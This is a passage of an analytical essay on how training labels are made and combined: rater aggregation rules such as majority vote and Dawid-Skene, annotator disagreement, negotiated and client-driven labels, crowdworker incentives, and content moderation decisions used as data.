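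Claimants' lawyers have begun using AI as well. Rabb (2026) reports on the trend for the insurance trade press in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements*, which opens with a lawyer who defends insurers. Payments for injuries have risen. In *Bodily Injury Is Now A Big Share of Auto Claims Payouts*, Jergler (2026) reports that they have overtaken payments for vehicle damage for the first time, and asks whether AI is partly responsible.

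Settlements began rising relative to medical bills before the recent spread of AI. The Insurance Research Council found that total settlements rose from $1.80 per dollar of medical bills in early 2018 to more than $2.30 by mid-2022. That is hard to reconcile with software steadily lowering compensation across the industry, though payments might have risen even faster without the software.

If both sides used models, the limit that M places on the feedback loop could weaken. *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* (Jergler, 2026) describes a hope that AI could help bring the two sides of a claim together. They may well agree more often if both use models trained on the same past settlements. But the claimant's idea of a fair amount would then also come from past recommendations, which is like setting k to 1 in the equation. With a 5% discount, R would fall by 5% every round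 and never level off. Claimants' lawyers would presumably notice and demand more, and if they succeeded, that could start a loop in the opposite direction.

Regulators have mostly responded with general duties. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, which many states have since issued as their own guidance. Insurers are expected to keep a written programme for managing their AI systems, including those for claims, and to check the quality of their data. Decisions made with AI must also comply with existing laws against unfair claims practices. The bulletin sets no rules about which settlements an insurer may use to fit a model, and no target like the payment rate.

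The agreement with Allstate was more specific, but it applied to one company and expired at the end of 2015. It required Allstate to tell claimants that it might use Colossus. Romano and Hunter also wanted insurers to give claimants the program's report on each claim, so that they could check it for missing injuries or reduced medical bills. The report would help someone whose adjuster had entered the wrong diagnosis, but it wouldn't show whether the curve was too low, because that depends on other people's settlements, which the claimant can't see.

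## Averaging and voting among raters

When several raters label the same item, the developer starts with all their answers and usually combines them into one label. In an insurance settlement, by contrast, the offers behind the final number are often lost. Raters have no reason to bargain because they gain nothing from a particular result, but the rule for combining their answers still determines whose view the model learns.

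### Majority vote, mean and median

Majority vote is the most popular rule, and Wallace, Cai and colleagues describe it as optimal when the raters are unbiased experts. It relies on raters being right more often than wrong and making their mistakes independently. If each rater has a 70% chance of being right, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a vote of five 84%. On a misleading item, where each rater has only a 40% chance, a vote of three is right 35% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure further.

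Averaging and voting only make sense if there is a right answer. If people have different ideas of what counts as rude, a majority vote records which idea was more common among the raters the developer hired.

Averaging assumes that ratings are estimates of one quantity, with errors that cancel out, and that the step from 1 to 2 is equal to the step from 4 to 5. Suppose four people rate the politeness of a sarcastic email from 1 to 5, and two miss the sarcasm. Their ratings are 1, 1, 5 and 5, which average to 3, a rating nobody gave. A bland email that all four rated 3 gets the same label, so a model trained on the averages can't learn that people disagreed about only one of the emails.

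The median, or middle rating, treats extreme answers as probable mistakes. If four people give 4, 4, 4 and 5 and a fifth hits 1 by accident, the mean drops from 4.25 to 3.6 but the median stays at 4. For the sarcastic email, the two middle ratings are 1 and 5, and the median is usually taken as the point halfway between them, which is again 3. A fifth rater alone could move the median to 1 or 5 by giving that rating.

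### How Dawid-Skene treats a consistent minority

All of these rules count raters equally, even if one of them is clicking at random. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates how reliable each rater is. They were dealing with noisy clinical measurements of patients, as Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) note in *How many labelers do you have?*

The model assumes that every item has one hidden true label, and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each answer, which depends on that label. The algorithm usually starts by treating the majority votes as true. It counts how often each rater gave each answer to items labelled "rude" and to items labelled "fine". It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is rude, giving more weight to reliable raters. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

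This deals well with someone who clicks at random, because their answers are unrelated to everyone else's and so get no weight. It can also use answers from a rater who has confused the two buttons, since a "rude" from that person is good evidence for "fine".

A model that estimates each rater's error rate does worse when raters consistently see things differently. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eli label 100 emails. They agree that 30 are rude and 30 are fine. The other 40 contain teasing, which Ana, Ben and Cara always call fine and Dev and Eli always call rude. By majority vote, 70 emails are fine. Dev and Eli called 40 of those 70 rude, so the model gives each of them an error rate of 57% on fine emails and gives the others an error rate of zero. Recalculating the labels with these error rates produces the same labels.

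Dev and Eli never contradicted themselves, and their matching answers suggest that they share a standard. But the model assumes that raters make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, so it can only count their answers as errors.

Suppose that Ana, Dev and Eli rate a new teasing email. A majority vote would label it "rude", but Dawid-Skene gives a 97% probability that it is fine, even if we give Ana a 2% error rate. The larger group needs more raters on the item to win a majority vote, but it can win with fewer under Dawid-Skene. That is an improvement if Dev and Eli have misunderstood the emails, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether they have.

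### What a model learns from a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of people would call a certain kind of email rude. Classifiers usually train on log loss, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label. If the developer keeps every answer and the model gives "rude" a probability of q, the average loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.6, so the model learns the actual split. If the majority label for every such email is "rude", the loss is just −log q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1. Both models would pick "rude", so they get the same accuracy score. But the model trained on majority labels treats these emails like ones that everybody finds rude.

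When a model is trained on majority votes, adding raters makes it more overconfident. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain kind of email rude. If five randomly chosen people rate each email, the majority says "rude" 68% of the time, and the model learns a probability of 0.68. With 101 raters per email, it learns 0.98. The extra raters identify the majority view more reliably, but they also make the model overstate further how many people hold it.

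An ordinary calibration test, which checks whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, may not detect that a model is missing disagreement among raters. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item that splits people 60 to 40. If the test counts the majority answer as correct, a model that is 100% confident in that answer has a calibration error of zero.

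### When majority labels are the safer choice

Cheng and colleagues worked out what majority voting loses in general. In their model, several raters answer yes or no to each example, and the chance of a yes is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the example's features. They compared logistic regression, a standard method for fitting such a curve, on all the answers and on the majority votes alone.

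With enough examples, training on majority votes and training on every rater's answer both find the right dividing line between yes and no, but only training on every answer also recovers the right probabilities. With majority votes, the fitted log-odds grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of raters, so the predictions become more extreme as raters are added.

Majority votes also discard information. With m raters per example, the variance in the estimated dividing line shrinks like 1/m if the developer uses every answer, but only like 1/√m with majority votes. Going from one rater to 100 would therefore cut the variance by a factor of about 100 using every answer, but only about 10 using majority votes. This is because a majority of 100 people will almost certainly say yes whether 80% or 90% of the population would. The majority label is informative only for examples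 where opinion is close to evenly split, and the more raters there are, the closer to even the split has to be.

These advantages depend on having the right curve. If raters follow different curves, or the developer assumes the wrong one, adding raters eventually stops improving the estimate based on all the answers. The majority-vote estimate keeps improving at its slower rate, because a large majority still tends to fall on the correct side of the line. Majority labels are safer for a developer who can't model how raters make mistakes and only needs a yes or no. They also lose little compared with using all the answers when most items are close to a coin flip. If the developer can estimate each rater's reliability accurately, combining those estimates with all the answers restores the faster rate.

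Cheng and colleagues tested these predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each photograph with 39 labels. Using all the labels gave lower error and better calibration than using majority votes. They also used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each. The choice of labels made little difference on the full set, since raters were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. On the 441 images where no more than 90% of raters agreed, using all the labels was again better.

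In a third test, with simulated raters, Dawid-Skene beat majority voting, and training on its probabilities worked better than on its single best labels. Using all the original answers beat both, but the simulated raters followed exactly the kind of curve the model assumed.

The bird test measured error against the raters' own answers, so it shows that the model predicted those answers better, but not that it was better at telling the birds apart.

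The theory also assumes that all raters have the same dividing line and differ only by chance and in reliability. A prediction of 0.6 could mean that each of ten people would call an email rude six times out of ten. But it could also come from six people who always call it rude and four who never do, in which case a majority vote overrules the same four people every time.

### Whether disagreement is carelessness

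Plank, in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as slips of attention, from what she calls human label variation, in which people do their best and still give different, plausible answers. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that only one of the answers can hold. In one of her examples, someone asks whether everything is OK and the other person replies, "I'm just mad at my agent," which could mean yes or no.

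Some of the best-known evidence comes from language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Plank reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied the whole spread of people's judgments and found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. Some developers delete such items, but Plank cites work showing that training only on high-agreement items can make a model worse.

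People disagree even more about emotions. In GoEmotions, a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments, three to five people labelled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the annotators chose the same emotion for 13.6% of the comments, and no two chose the same one for 6.3%. With so many similar categories to choose from, low agreement alone doesn't show that people have stable differences.

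The disagreement is partly predictable from the text. Inoshita and colleagues tested a small language model trained on GoEmotions and found that its uncertainty about a comment had a correlation of 0.47 with the spread of human answers. If people had slipped at random, the text wouldn't have predicted where they disagreed. But a confusing comment could also cause more slips, so the correlation doesn't prove that each person would give the same answer again.

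Vague instructions also cause raters to disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently coded the same political texts twice, the second time with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the apparent difference of opinion had come from gaps in the instructions. Like Aroyo and Welty, though, they warn that a rule can raise agreement while making the labels less accurate.

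### Separating the item, the rater and the setting

Chew and colleagues extended their formula for an annotator's errors, described earlier, to allow the true label to differ between annotators. They tested it on VariErr, a set of 500 language inference items that four people labelled, explaining each label in writing. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them.

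The researchers estimated how much three outcomes varied from item to item and from person to person: whether a label differed from the consensus, whether annotators rejected their own earlier label, and whether a judge accepted a given label, including other people's. The figures below are standard deviations on the log-odds scale, so a larger number means the item or person had more influence on the outcome.

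| Source of variation | Differs from consensus | Annotator rejects own label | Judge accepts label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Person who labelled | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Person who judged | – | – | 1.08 |
| Pairing of labeller and judge | – | – | 0.48 |
| Setting | 0.22 | – | – |

If the consensus counts as the truth, the item matters most in whether an annotator makes an error. Chew and colleagues found that the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items. However, they called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so that result is close to being true by definition.

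If each annotator's own later verdict counts as the truth, the item has little effect on whether a label is correct. A typical annotator rejected only about 7% of their own labels, and rejections were less common on ambiguous items, which is hard to explain if people had been guessing there. But the annotators reread their explanations instead of labelling the items from scratch, so a good explanation may have persuaded them again.

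Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit personal truths better than a single shared one. I am more cautious about the judging results, where items mattered almost as much as judges. A large difference between judges may only mean that some were stricter with everyone. The pairing effect is better evidence that certain people read sentences in the same way, but it is smaller, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that it could also come from a shared shortcut.

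There were also only four annotators. The figure for the setting should capture things like tiredness, but it comes from scoring the same label in two ways. Nobody relabelled the items on another day, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a person's answers change with circumstances.

### Scoring a model against each rater's stable opinion

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to remove the effect of raters' inconsistency from a model's test score. They estimate how consistent raters are with themselves and use this to separate each rater's stable opinion from noise. They then compare every prediction with each rater's stable opinion instead of one combined label.

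Suppose six of ten people call a comment toxic and four don't, but one of the four made a mistake and would normally have called it toxic. A model that answers "toxic" scores 100% against the majority label, 60% against the raw answers and 70% against the stable opinions. Correcting the mistake therefore raises the model's score by 10 points. The remaining 30-point gap comes from the three people who really disagree.

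For toxic comment detection, the correction cut a model's ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5.

The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a much better model was possible. In the example, a model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most seven of the ten people, a limit that testing against majority labels hides. A model that keeps raters separate could do better.

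### Whether language models can predict the split

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. If the models could predict how people would divide over each item's label, developers could keep information about disagreement without paying dozens of people to label every item.

Models are fairly good at identifying which items are contentious. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same texts and instructions as the human coders in 14 classification tasks. They scored disagreement among the models from 0, when all gave the same answer, to 0.5, for an even split. In the tasks where the human coders were more consistent, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where all three coders agreed and 0.25 on texts that divided them. But the coders were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students in political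 science, so this doesn't show how a broader group would have split.

Predicting the size of a split among annotators is harder. Ni and colleagues had models predict what share of annotators would apply a given label in tasks on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking for the share directly worked much better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers.

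They also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding correct answers on tasks such as mathematics. On items where the minority view had at least a third of the votes, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of comparisons. The researchers read 40 examples to find out why, and found that the reasoning models mostly answered as if every annotator would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models took people's different backgrounds into account.

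Small models trained on thousands of human answers often predicted disagreement better than the large ones. For negative emotions, the best small model's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with actual disagreement, compared with 0.44 for the best large model. On closely divided chatbot preferences, a small model's predicted share was off by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the best large model. But always guessing about 50% does well on such items, and on a random sample of preferences, the same small model's predictions had almost no relation to how much people disagreed.

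Inoshita and colleagues found a similar advantage for training on human answers. The model trained on GoEmotions had a correlation of 0.47 with human uncertainty about emotions, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the four language models they tested without such training. This comparison may exaggerate the gap because the trained model may have seen some of the test comments before, and because the researchers measured the other models' uncertainty by sampling repeated answers, the method that Ni and colleagues found weaker.

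Reasoning itself may not be what makes models worse at predicting disagreement among raters. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reasoning models' answers before and after they wrote out their reasoning, using language inference items with 100 human judgments each. In nearly every case, reasoning brought the models' probabilities closer to the human split. Ni and colleagues also found that ordinary chat models usually improved when told to reason step by step. Both results would make sense if considering different views helps, but training a model to find one correct answer hurts.

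Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning that another had written. The reasoning almost completely determined the accuracy of the top answer, but how closely the results matched the split among human raters depended mostly on which model read it. Better reasoning may therefore change a model's answer without much improving its estimate of how many people would disagree. Most models in these tests of the split were small or openly available, so the strongest current models may do better.

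Some developers try to recreate disagreement by asking a model to play different people. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) calls such methods "methodologically limited". In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers gave models the writing and doctoral dissertations of particular experts and asked which labels those experts would choose, but the answers varied relatively little. Models from different companies varied much more than models from the same company, so the researchers used one from each of six companies. This can help find difficult items, but a vote among the six would reflect differences between companies' models, which may not match differences between people.

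## Labels settled by discussion, senior reviewers and paying clients

Majority votes and averages combine raters' answers without having anyone reconsider. Many teams instead have raters talk until they agree, or let a senior colleague or the client paying for the labels decide. Raters can then correct something they overlooked, which no voting rule allows. But they can also drop a good answer because the person who disagrees is more senior, more stubborn or in charge of the pay.

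### Negotiated agreement

Social scientists who study interviews or online conversations tag each passage with a code, such as "asks a question" or "offers a solution", much as annotators label training data. In negotiated agreement, two or more coders tag the same passages separately, then discuss the passages they tagged differently and try to agree on one code for each. Garrison, Cleveland-Innes and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting methodological issues in transcript analysis*, advise researchers who study online classes to consider this method when the coders don't yet know the coding scheme well.

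In a 2013 article, Campbell, Quincy and colleagues set out a procedure for coding interview transcripts. Researchers first divide the text into units, because two coders can appear to disagree if one tags a sentence and the other tags the whole paragraph. They then revise the codes until the coders agree often enough. One knowledgeable coder can then code all the transcripts alone, so the reliability of many labels that only one person has seen is inferred from agreement on a sample.

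The procedure accepts either of two measures. Intercoder reliability is how often coders choose the same code while working separately, and intercoder agreement also counts the codes they settle on afterwards. If two coders tag 100 passages, match on 60, and settle 36 of the other 40 through discussion, reliability is 60% but agreement is 96%. The higher figure reflects the coders' willingness to settle, and it would be the same whether they had found 36 mistakes or the junior coder had given way 36 times.

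Keeping each coder's first answers would show who gave way, but the junior coder may have given way because the senior one was right. A better check is to have both people code new passages separately. If the discussion cleared up the scheme, they should now match on more than 60 in 100 passages. Even if they do, the junior coder may only have learned to predict the senior one's answers.

Machine learning researchers also settle labels by discussion. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined whether published papers report where their labels came from. Every week, five undergraduates each labelled the same batch of papers. The research scientist leading the project picked out the disagreements and chaired a meeting to discuss them. The team tried to reach a consensus rather than vote, and the leader had the final say if they couldn't. The students were working for course credit, which gave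 them a reason to defer to the leader, although nothing in the study suggests that they did.

### How three eye specialists agreed on a grade

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-point scale from "none" to "proliferative". Their grades often differ, and earlier studies put the kappa between graders at 0.40 to 0.65. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how grades change when specialists discuss them.

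Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs separately, then discussed every image on which they differed until all three agreed. The final grade differed from their original majority grade on 113 images, or about 6%, and was more severe in 97 of those cases. The final grades put 210 images at "moderate" or worse. A majority vote would have missed 25 of these, or about 12%, while each specialist working alone had missed between 18% and 26%.

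Some of these changes look like corrected mistakes. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the images, and a retina specialist examined the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the final grade. The most common reason for the difference, in 69 cases, was that the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 39 cases, the disagreement was over whether a mark was real or caused by something like dust on the lens. Dust tends to leave the same mark on many photographs, so a doctor who notices the pattern can show the others.

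Other changes came from the specialists agreeing on more precise definitions of the grades. The official definitions didn't settle, for example, whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe. Many of the disagreements disappeared once the three specialists had settled such questions among themselves, though three others might have drawn the line elsewhere.

The cutoff also mattered for a second condition, swelling at the centre of the retina, which doctors can infer from fatty deposits near the centre of vision. Some of the specialists counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the standard protocol allowed only one (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). The specialists agreed on one diameter for the test images, but the standard for the images used to tune the model was two. A deposit one and a half diameters from the centre therefore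 counted as disease in the tuning set but not in the test set.

The study has no independent measure of the disease, such as a more detailed scan, so "missed" means that a grade was lower than the one the three specialists later agreed on. One specialist's initial grades were closer to the final grades, with a kappa of 0.91 against 0.82 and 0.80 for the other two. That specialist may have been the most accurate or the most persuasive.

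Krause and colleagues then tested models against both sets of labels. For detecting moderate or worse disease, an earlier model scored an AUC of 0.952 against the majority grades and 0.942 against the discussed grades. Their final model scored 0.986 against both. They trained it on about 1.7 million images with ordinary grades and used only 3,737 more, with discussed grades, to choose its design and settings. But they also added training data, sharpened the images and changed the type of network, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the discussions.

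### When discussion corrects errors and when it produces assent

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested discussion on two tasks with 316 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The first task had right answers, and workers used written definitions to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. In the second, which had no clear standard, they decided whether a product review was sarcastic.

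Workers first answered alone. The researchers then put workers who disagreed into groups of three, where they argued for two rounds by text chat under made-up names. Each worker then gave a final answer in private and could choose "irresolvable" instead of either label. After dropouts, 308 groups remained, about a third of them with only two members.

On the sentences with known answers, discussion made individual workers significantly more accurate. Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without discussion. The 24 workers who just took a second look didn't improve, and neither did the 26 who also saw how others had voted. The benefit seems to have come from the arguments, though with groups this small, the researchers could have missed a modest effect of seeing the votes. They also left "irresolvable" answers out of the accuracy score, which may have helped the discussion groups by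 removing some of the hardest cases.

Workers said they changed their minds when someone pointed to an overlooked detail, a false assumption or the written definition. Groups were much less likely to agree if their members blamed the disagreement on a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. If everyone in a group blamed taste, the odds of agreement were about 88% lower than if nobody did. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

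Groups were no less likely to agree about sarcasm than about the sentences, so agreement isn't good evidence that there was a right answer. Groups that agreed about the sentences were less likely to be correct if their members thought the case needed more expertise than they had.

The researchers also looked for groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. Of 136 groups that began two against one, about half ended with the majority's answer. This is limited evidence against groupthink, because the other half includes groups that never agreed. If all of those other groups had stayed split, the result would have been the same even though no majority had changed its mind.

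Groups were more likely to agree, and to be right, when one member wrote much more than the others. The researchers had expected balanced discussions to work better. Perhaps the person who had spotted the answer did most of the explaining. On a question of taste, the same pattern could mean that whoever wrote the most persuaded the others.

Discussion can greatly improve accuracy when there is a correct answer to find. *Cicero* (2018) trained workers to argue over several turns, and their accuracy on a word-association game rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. But such discussions are hard to arrange because everyone has to be online at the same time. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) therefore separates cases in which people lack context from those in which they hold different views, because extra information may be enough to resolve the first kind. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) replaces the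 other workers with a language model that asks Socratic questions, and tests it on the same two tasks as Schaekermann and colleagues. The worker then has no senior colleague to please, although the model's questions could still steer the answer.

### When one expert decides

Letting one person's answer stand takes less work than discussing each disagreement. For *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), a biomedical expert and a computer scientist each labelled 200 abstracts of scientific papers. Their agreement was good but not perfect, with a kappa of 0.788. The researchers treated the biomedical expert's labels as the gold standard, so the computer scientist's label counted as wrong wherever the two differed.

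This was a reasonable choice for biomedical papers, but it meant that nobody could discover a mistake by the biomedical expert. The computer scientist still had some influence, because the researchers used some of that person's labels to remove workers who performed badly. A worker who agreed with the biomedical expert could in principle have been removed before anyone compared their labels.

### What the paying client decides

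In commercial labelling, the most senior reviewer is often the client. Miceli and colleagues found that annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia mostly took their doubts to superiors instead of discussing them with one another. In Buenos Aires, a question went from the annotator to a reviewer, then to a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client. When the researchers asked what quality meant, people at both companies said in different words that it meant doing what the client expects.

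In one project in Sofia, annotators looked at photographs of damaged cars, picked the damaged part, outlined the damage, and chose its type and severity from the client's list. The company's founder believed the client was building a tool for insurers, but the annotators didn't know what the labels were for. If their work became inconsistent, the manager called them in for an "alignment meeting". These meetings resembled negotiated agreement, except that the annotators were trying to agree on the client's view rather than their own.

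Under the power test, severity labels like these could depend on who is paying. An insurer might prefer a scale that counts a dent as minor, while a repair shop might not. There is no sign that this client chose its scale for that reason, but outsiders can't check because the client considered its labels a business advantage and asked the researchers not to publish them.

In another project, the Sofia team sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity for a local technology company. The instructions listed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Almost all the annotation company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, so most of them had no obvious place in the list. Yet the annotator who managed the project told the researchers that "everything is clear" and that nobody had asked him any questions about it.

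Miceli and colleagues conclude that annotators come to see the client's categories as natural. That may be right, but many of the workers in Sofia spoke limited English, and the founder chose which of them the researchers would interview. Annotators interviewed under those conditions might give short, cheerful answers whatever they thought. The client's authority also helped annotators in some ways, since they had tight deadlines and found the work easier with clear instructions.

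A dataset may contain no disagreements just because getting a second answer would have cost too much. When the team in Buenos Aires counted vehicles at the petrol station, each annotator counted one type, because that was faster. The quality analyst worried about how to check the counts but said the client wouldn't pay for a second person to repeat them.

All of this evidence comes from observation and interviews. Miceli and colleagues didn't have anyone relabel the cars or the faces under different instructions. They do recommend that datasets come with a record of whose categories the annotators used and who resolved their disagreements, which would at least make such a comparison possible.

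In companies with their own experts, data scientists often write the labelling rules. For *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), Muller and colleagues studied labelling teams that included subject experts, and found three ways of working. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) summarises them from the original interviews with fifteen data scientists. Some teams wrote detailed guidelines before labelling anything, some revised their guidelines as they went, and others improvised.

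A team that labels emails as rude might decide halfway through that sarcasm counts. Unless someone rechecks the earlier emails, the dataset will use two definitions of rudeness for the same label. A team that fixes its rules at the start avoids this, but may be stuck with a definition nobody had tried on real emails. The interviews describe how teams worked but don't measure which approach gave better labels.

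### Why raters guess the expected answer

Online workers usually get paid only if the person or company that posted the job accepts their work. According to *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), an earlier survey found that 94% of them had had work rejected or gone unpaid at least once. That figure doesn't show how often rejections happen, since a single one is enough for a worker to be counted. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) adds that unclear instructions often cause the rejections, and that workers have few ways to ask what went wrong.

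Workers who have a task rejected can lose access to future jobs as well as the fee. Schaekermann and colleagues, for instance, recruited only people who had completed at least 500 tasks and had 90% of their work accepted. Rules like this keep out careless workers, but they could also exclude someone who argues with too many requesters.

Suppose a requester pays three raters a bonus for matching the majority, and 70% of people would call a certain comment fine. A rater who finds it rude and says so will match the majority if at least one of the other two agrees, which has a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance. If the rater says "fine" instead, the chance of matching rises to 1 − 0.3² = 91%. If everyone who finds the comment rude reasons this way, all three raters say "fine" and the dataset records perfect agreement. Keeping every individual answer doesn't recover the raters' real opinions, because they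 changed their answers before submitting them.

Such a bonus makes more sense when most careful people would find the right answer, because it then rewards effort, and someone who clicks at random will often miss out. But on questions of taste it rewards conformity, and a requester often doesn't know which kind of question an item is.

Schaekermann and colleagues tried to manage these incentives in two ways. They gave extra labelling to workers with few disagreements to discuss, so that nobody could save time by giving the answer others were likely to give. They also offered 50 cents, half of what a worker earned for a 15-minute stage, for each disputed case on which the whole group chose the expert's answer. Because they had expert answers for only a few cases, they paid the bonus to every group that agreed on a label.

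Even as first offered, the bonus paid nothing to a worker who was sure of the right answer unless the others came to agree. Everyone in the discussion groups was offered the same bonus, so the study can't show how many people gave in for the money. To find out, researchers would have to vary the bonus at random and compare the labels.

For now, the better evidence that workers try to please requesters comes from what they say. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) reports interviews with people who had tagged misogynistic tweets. One worker warned that ignoring the instructions could lead to a rejected task or no more work from that requester. But the same worker sometimes put personal values first: "Sometimes I get in trouble for it, but I think it's worth it."

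Another annotator had learned from earlier jobs to assume that real hate speech should include something like a call to violence. One client's definition can therefore enter another client's dataset through the people who work for both, without either client having a record of it.

Workers who can see other people's answers may copy them. A checklist in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) warns requesters about this, using the example of workers who rate a product as relevant to a search because most others have. The simplest precaution is to hide the other answers until everyone has answered, as Krause and Schaekermann did.

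### The Consensus Trap and people who check machine labels

*The Consensus Trap* gathers much of the research on these pressures. Munir and colleagues began with 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search narrowed these to 3,043, screening titles and abstracts left 489, and a full reading left 346. The reviewers discussed any disagreement about whether to include a paper until they reached a consensus, so the review's own selection was also negotiated. They then grouped the papers by theme.

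The review argues that the threat of not being paid leads workers, especially in poorer countries, to hide their own view and guess what the requester wants, which it calls "performative alignment". Workers also spend about a third of their time on unpaid tasks such as searching for jobs, which gives them a reason to hurry and choose a safe, generic answer. As evidence, the review cites a study in which volunteers with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid workers. But those volunteers also knew more about the subject, so their advantage may have had little to do with pay.

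The review is good evidence that many researchers have described the problem. It doesn't combine experimental results or estimate how many labels change when workers fear rejection, and it leaves out journals and most research published in other languages.

Munir and colleagues also describe a shift from people writing labels to people checking labels proposed by a model. They report that checkers are significantly more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. Unlike the account of workers pleasing requesters, this claim can be tested directly in experiments that compare answers given with and without a suggestion. The review cites several studies but doesn't give the size of the effect in any of them.

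Accepting a suggestion may take one click, while rejecting it means reading the item closely and perhaps explaining the change. Suppose a model proposes 100 labels, 10 of them wrong, and the checker notices 4. The final dataset has 6 errors instead of 10. But the checker has accepted 96 suggestions, so the model appears to be 96% accurate when it is 90% accurate.

A checker who sees a model's suggested label first might give a different answer than they would have alone. Developers could detect this by having people label a random sample of items without seeing the suggestions. This would be most useful on questions of taste, where other reviewers wouldn't flag a reasonable suggestion as a mistake.

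## Content moderation decisions as labels

Social media companies pay people to decide whether posts break their rules, and each decision to leave a post up or take it down can become a training label. Like the annotators in Sofia, moderators work with definitions that someone else wrote. But their labels can change again after an audit or an appeal, and the people who ask for the change often risk losing a job or an audience.

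### From a written policy to a training label

Suppose a platform is writing a rule about posts that compare people to animals. Its safety team wants a complete ban. The lawyers worry about laws that protect political speech, the sales team worries about advertisers leaving, and the staff who deal with governments don't want the company to look biased. They settle on a ban with an exception for insults aimed at politicians.

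A user then calls a school board member a rat. A moderator decides that a school board member isn't a politician and removes the post. An auditor, who rechecks a sample of decisions, marks this as a mistake. The moderator disputes the mark and loses. The user also appeals, but the moderator who handles the appeal agrees with the first one, so the post stays down. A model trained on the company's enforcement records would learn to remove the post, while one trained on its audits would learn to allow it.

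Moderators have good reason to dispute audit results. *The Trauma Floor* (2019), an article by Casey Newton in The Verge, draws on interviews with people who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor in Phoenix. Each made about 1,500 decisions a week, of which auditors checked 50 or 60. The accuracy target was 95%, which allows three mistakes in 60 posts. A moderator who agreed with the auditors 95% of the time on average would still miss that target about one week in three by chance. Moderators could dispute each mark against them, and one former auditor said some had threatened him over his rulings.

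A label changed after such a dispute may be more accurate, or the auditor may have changed it to avoid trouble. Moderators had no reason to dispute a mark in their favour, so a mistake that the auditor shared would stay in the data. Auditors never looked at about 96% of the decisions.

Users' appeals also correct mistakes unevenly. Suppose moderators wrongly remove 50 posts and wrongly leave up 50 others. If half of the people whose posts were removed appeal and win, 25 wrong removals remain. Most of the 50 posts that should have been removed will stay up, because few readers care enough to contest those decisions. A model trained on the corrected records would be somewhat more permissive than the policy.

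The company can also change which label is correct for the same post. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made, and in May it stopped. In January 2025 its owner, Meta, rewrote its rules on hateful conduct to allow some statements it had banned, including allegations of mental illness based on sexual orientation. A model trained on decisions from before and after such a change gets identical posts with opposite labels. Unless the data include the date or the policy version, the model can only learn how often each label occurred.

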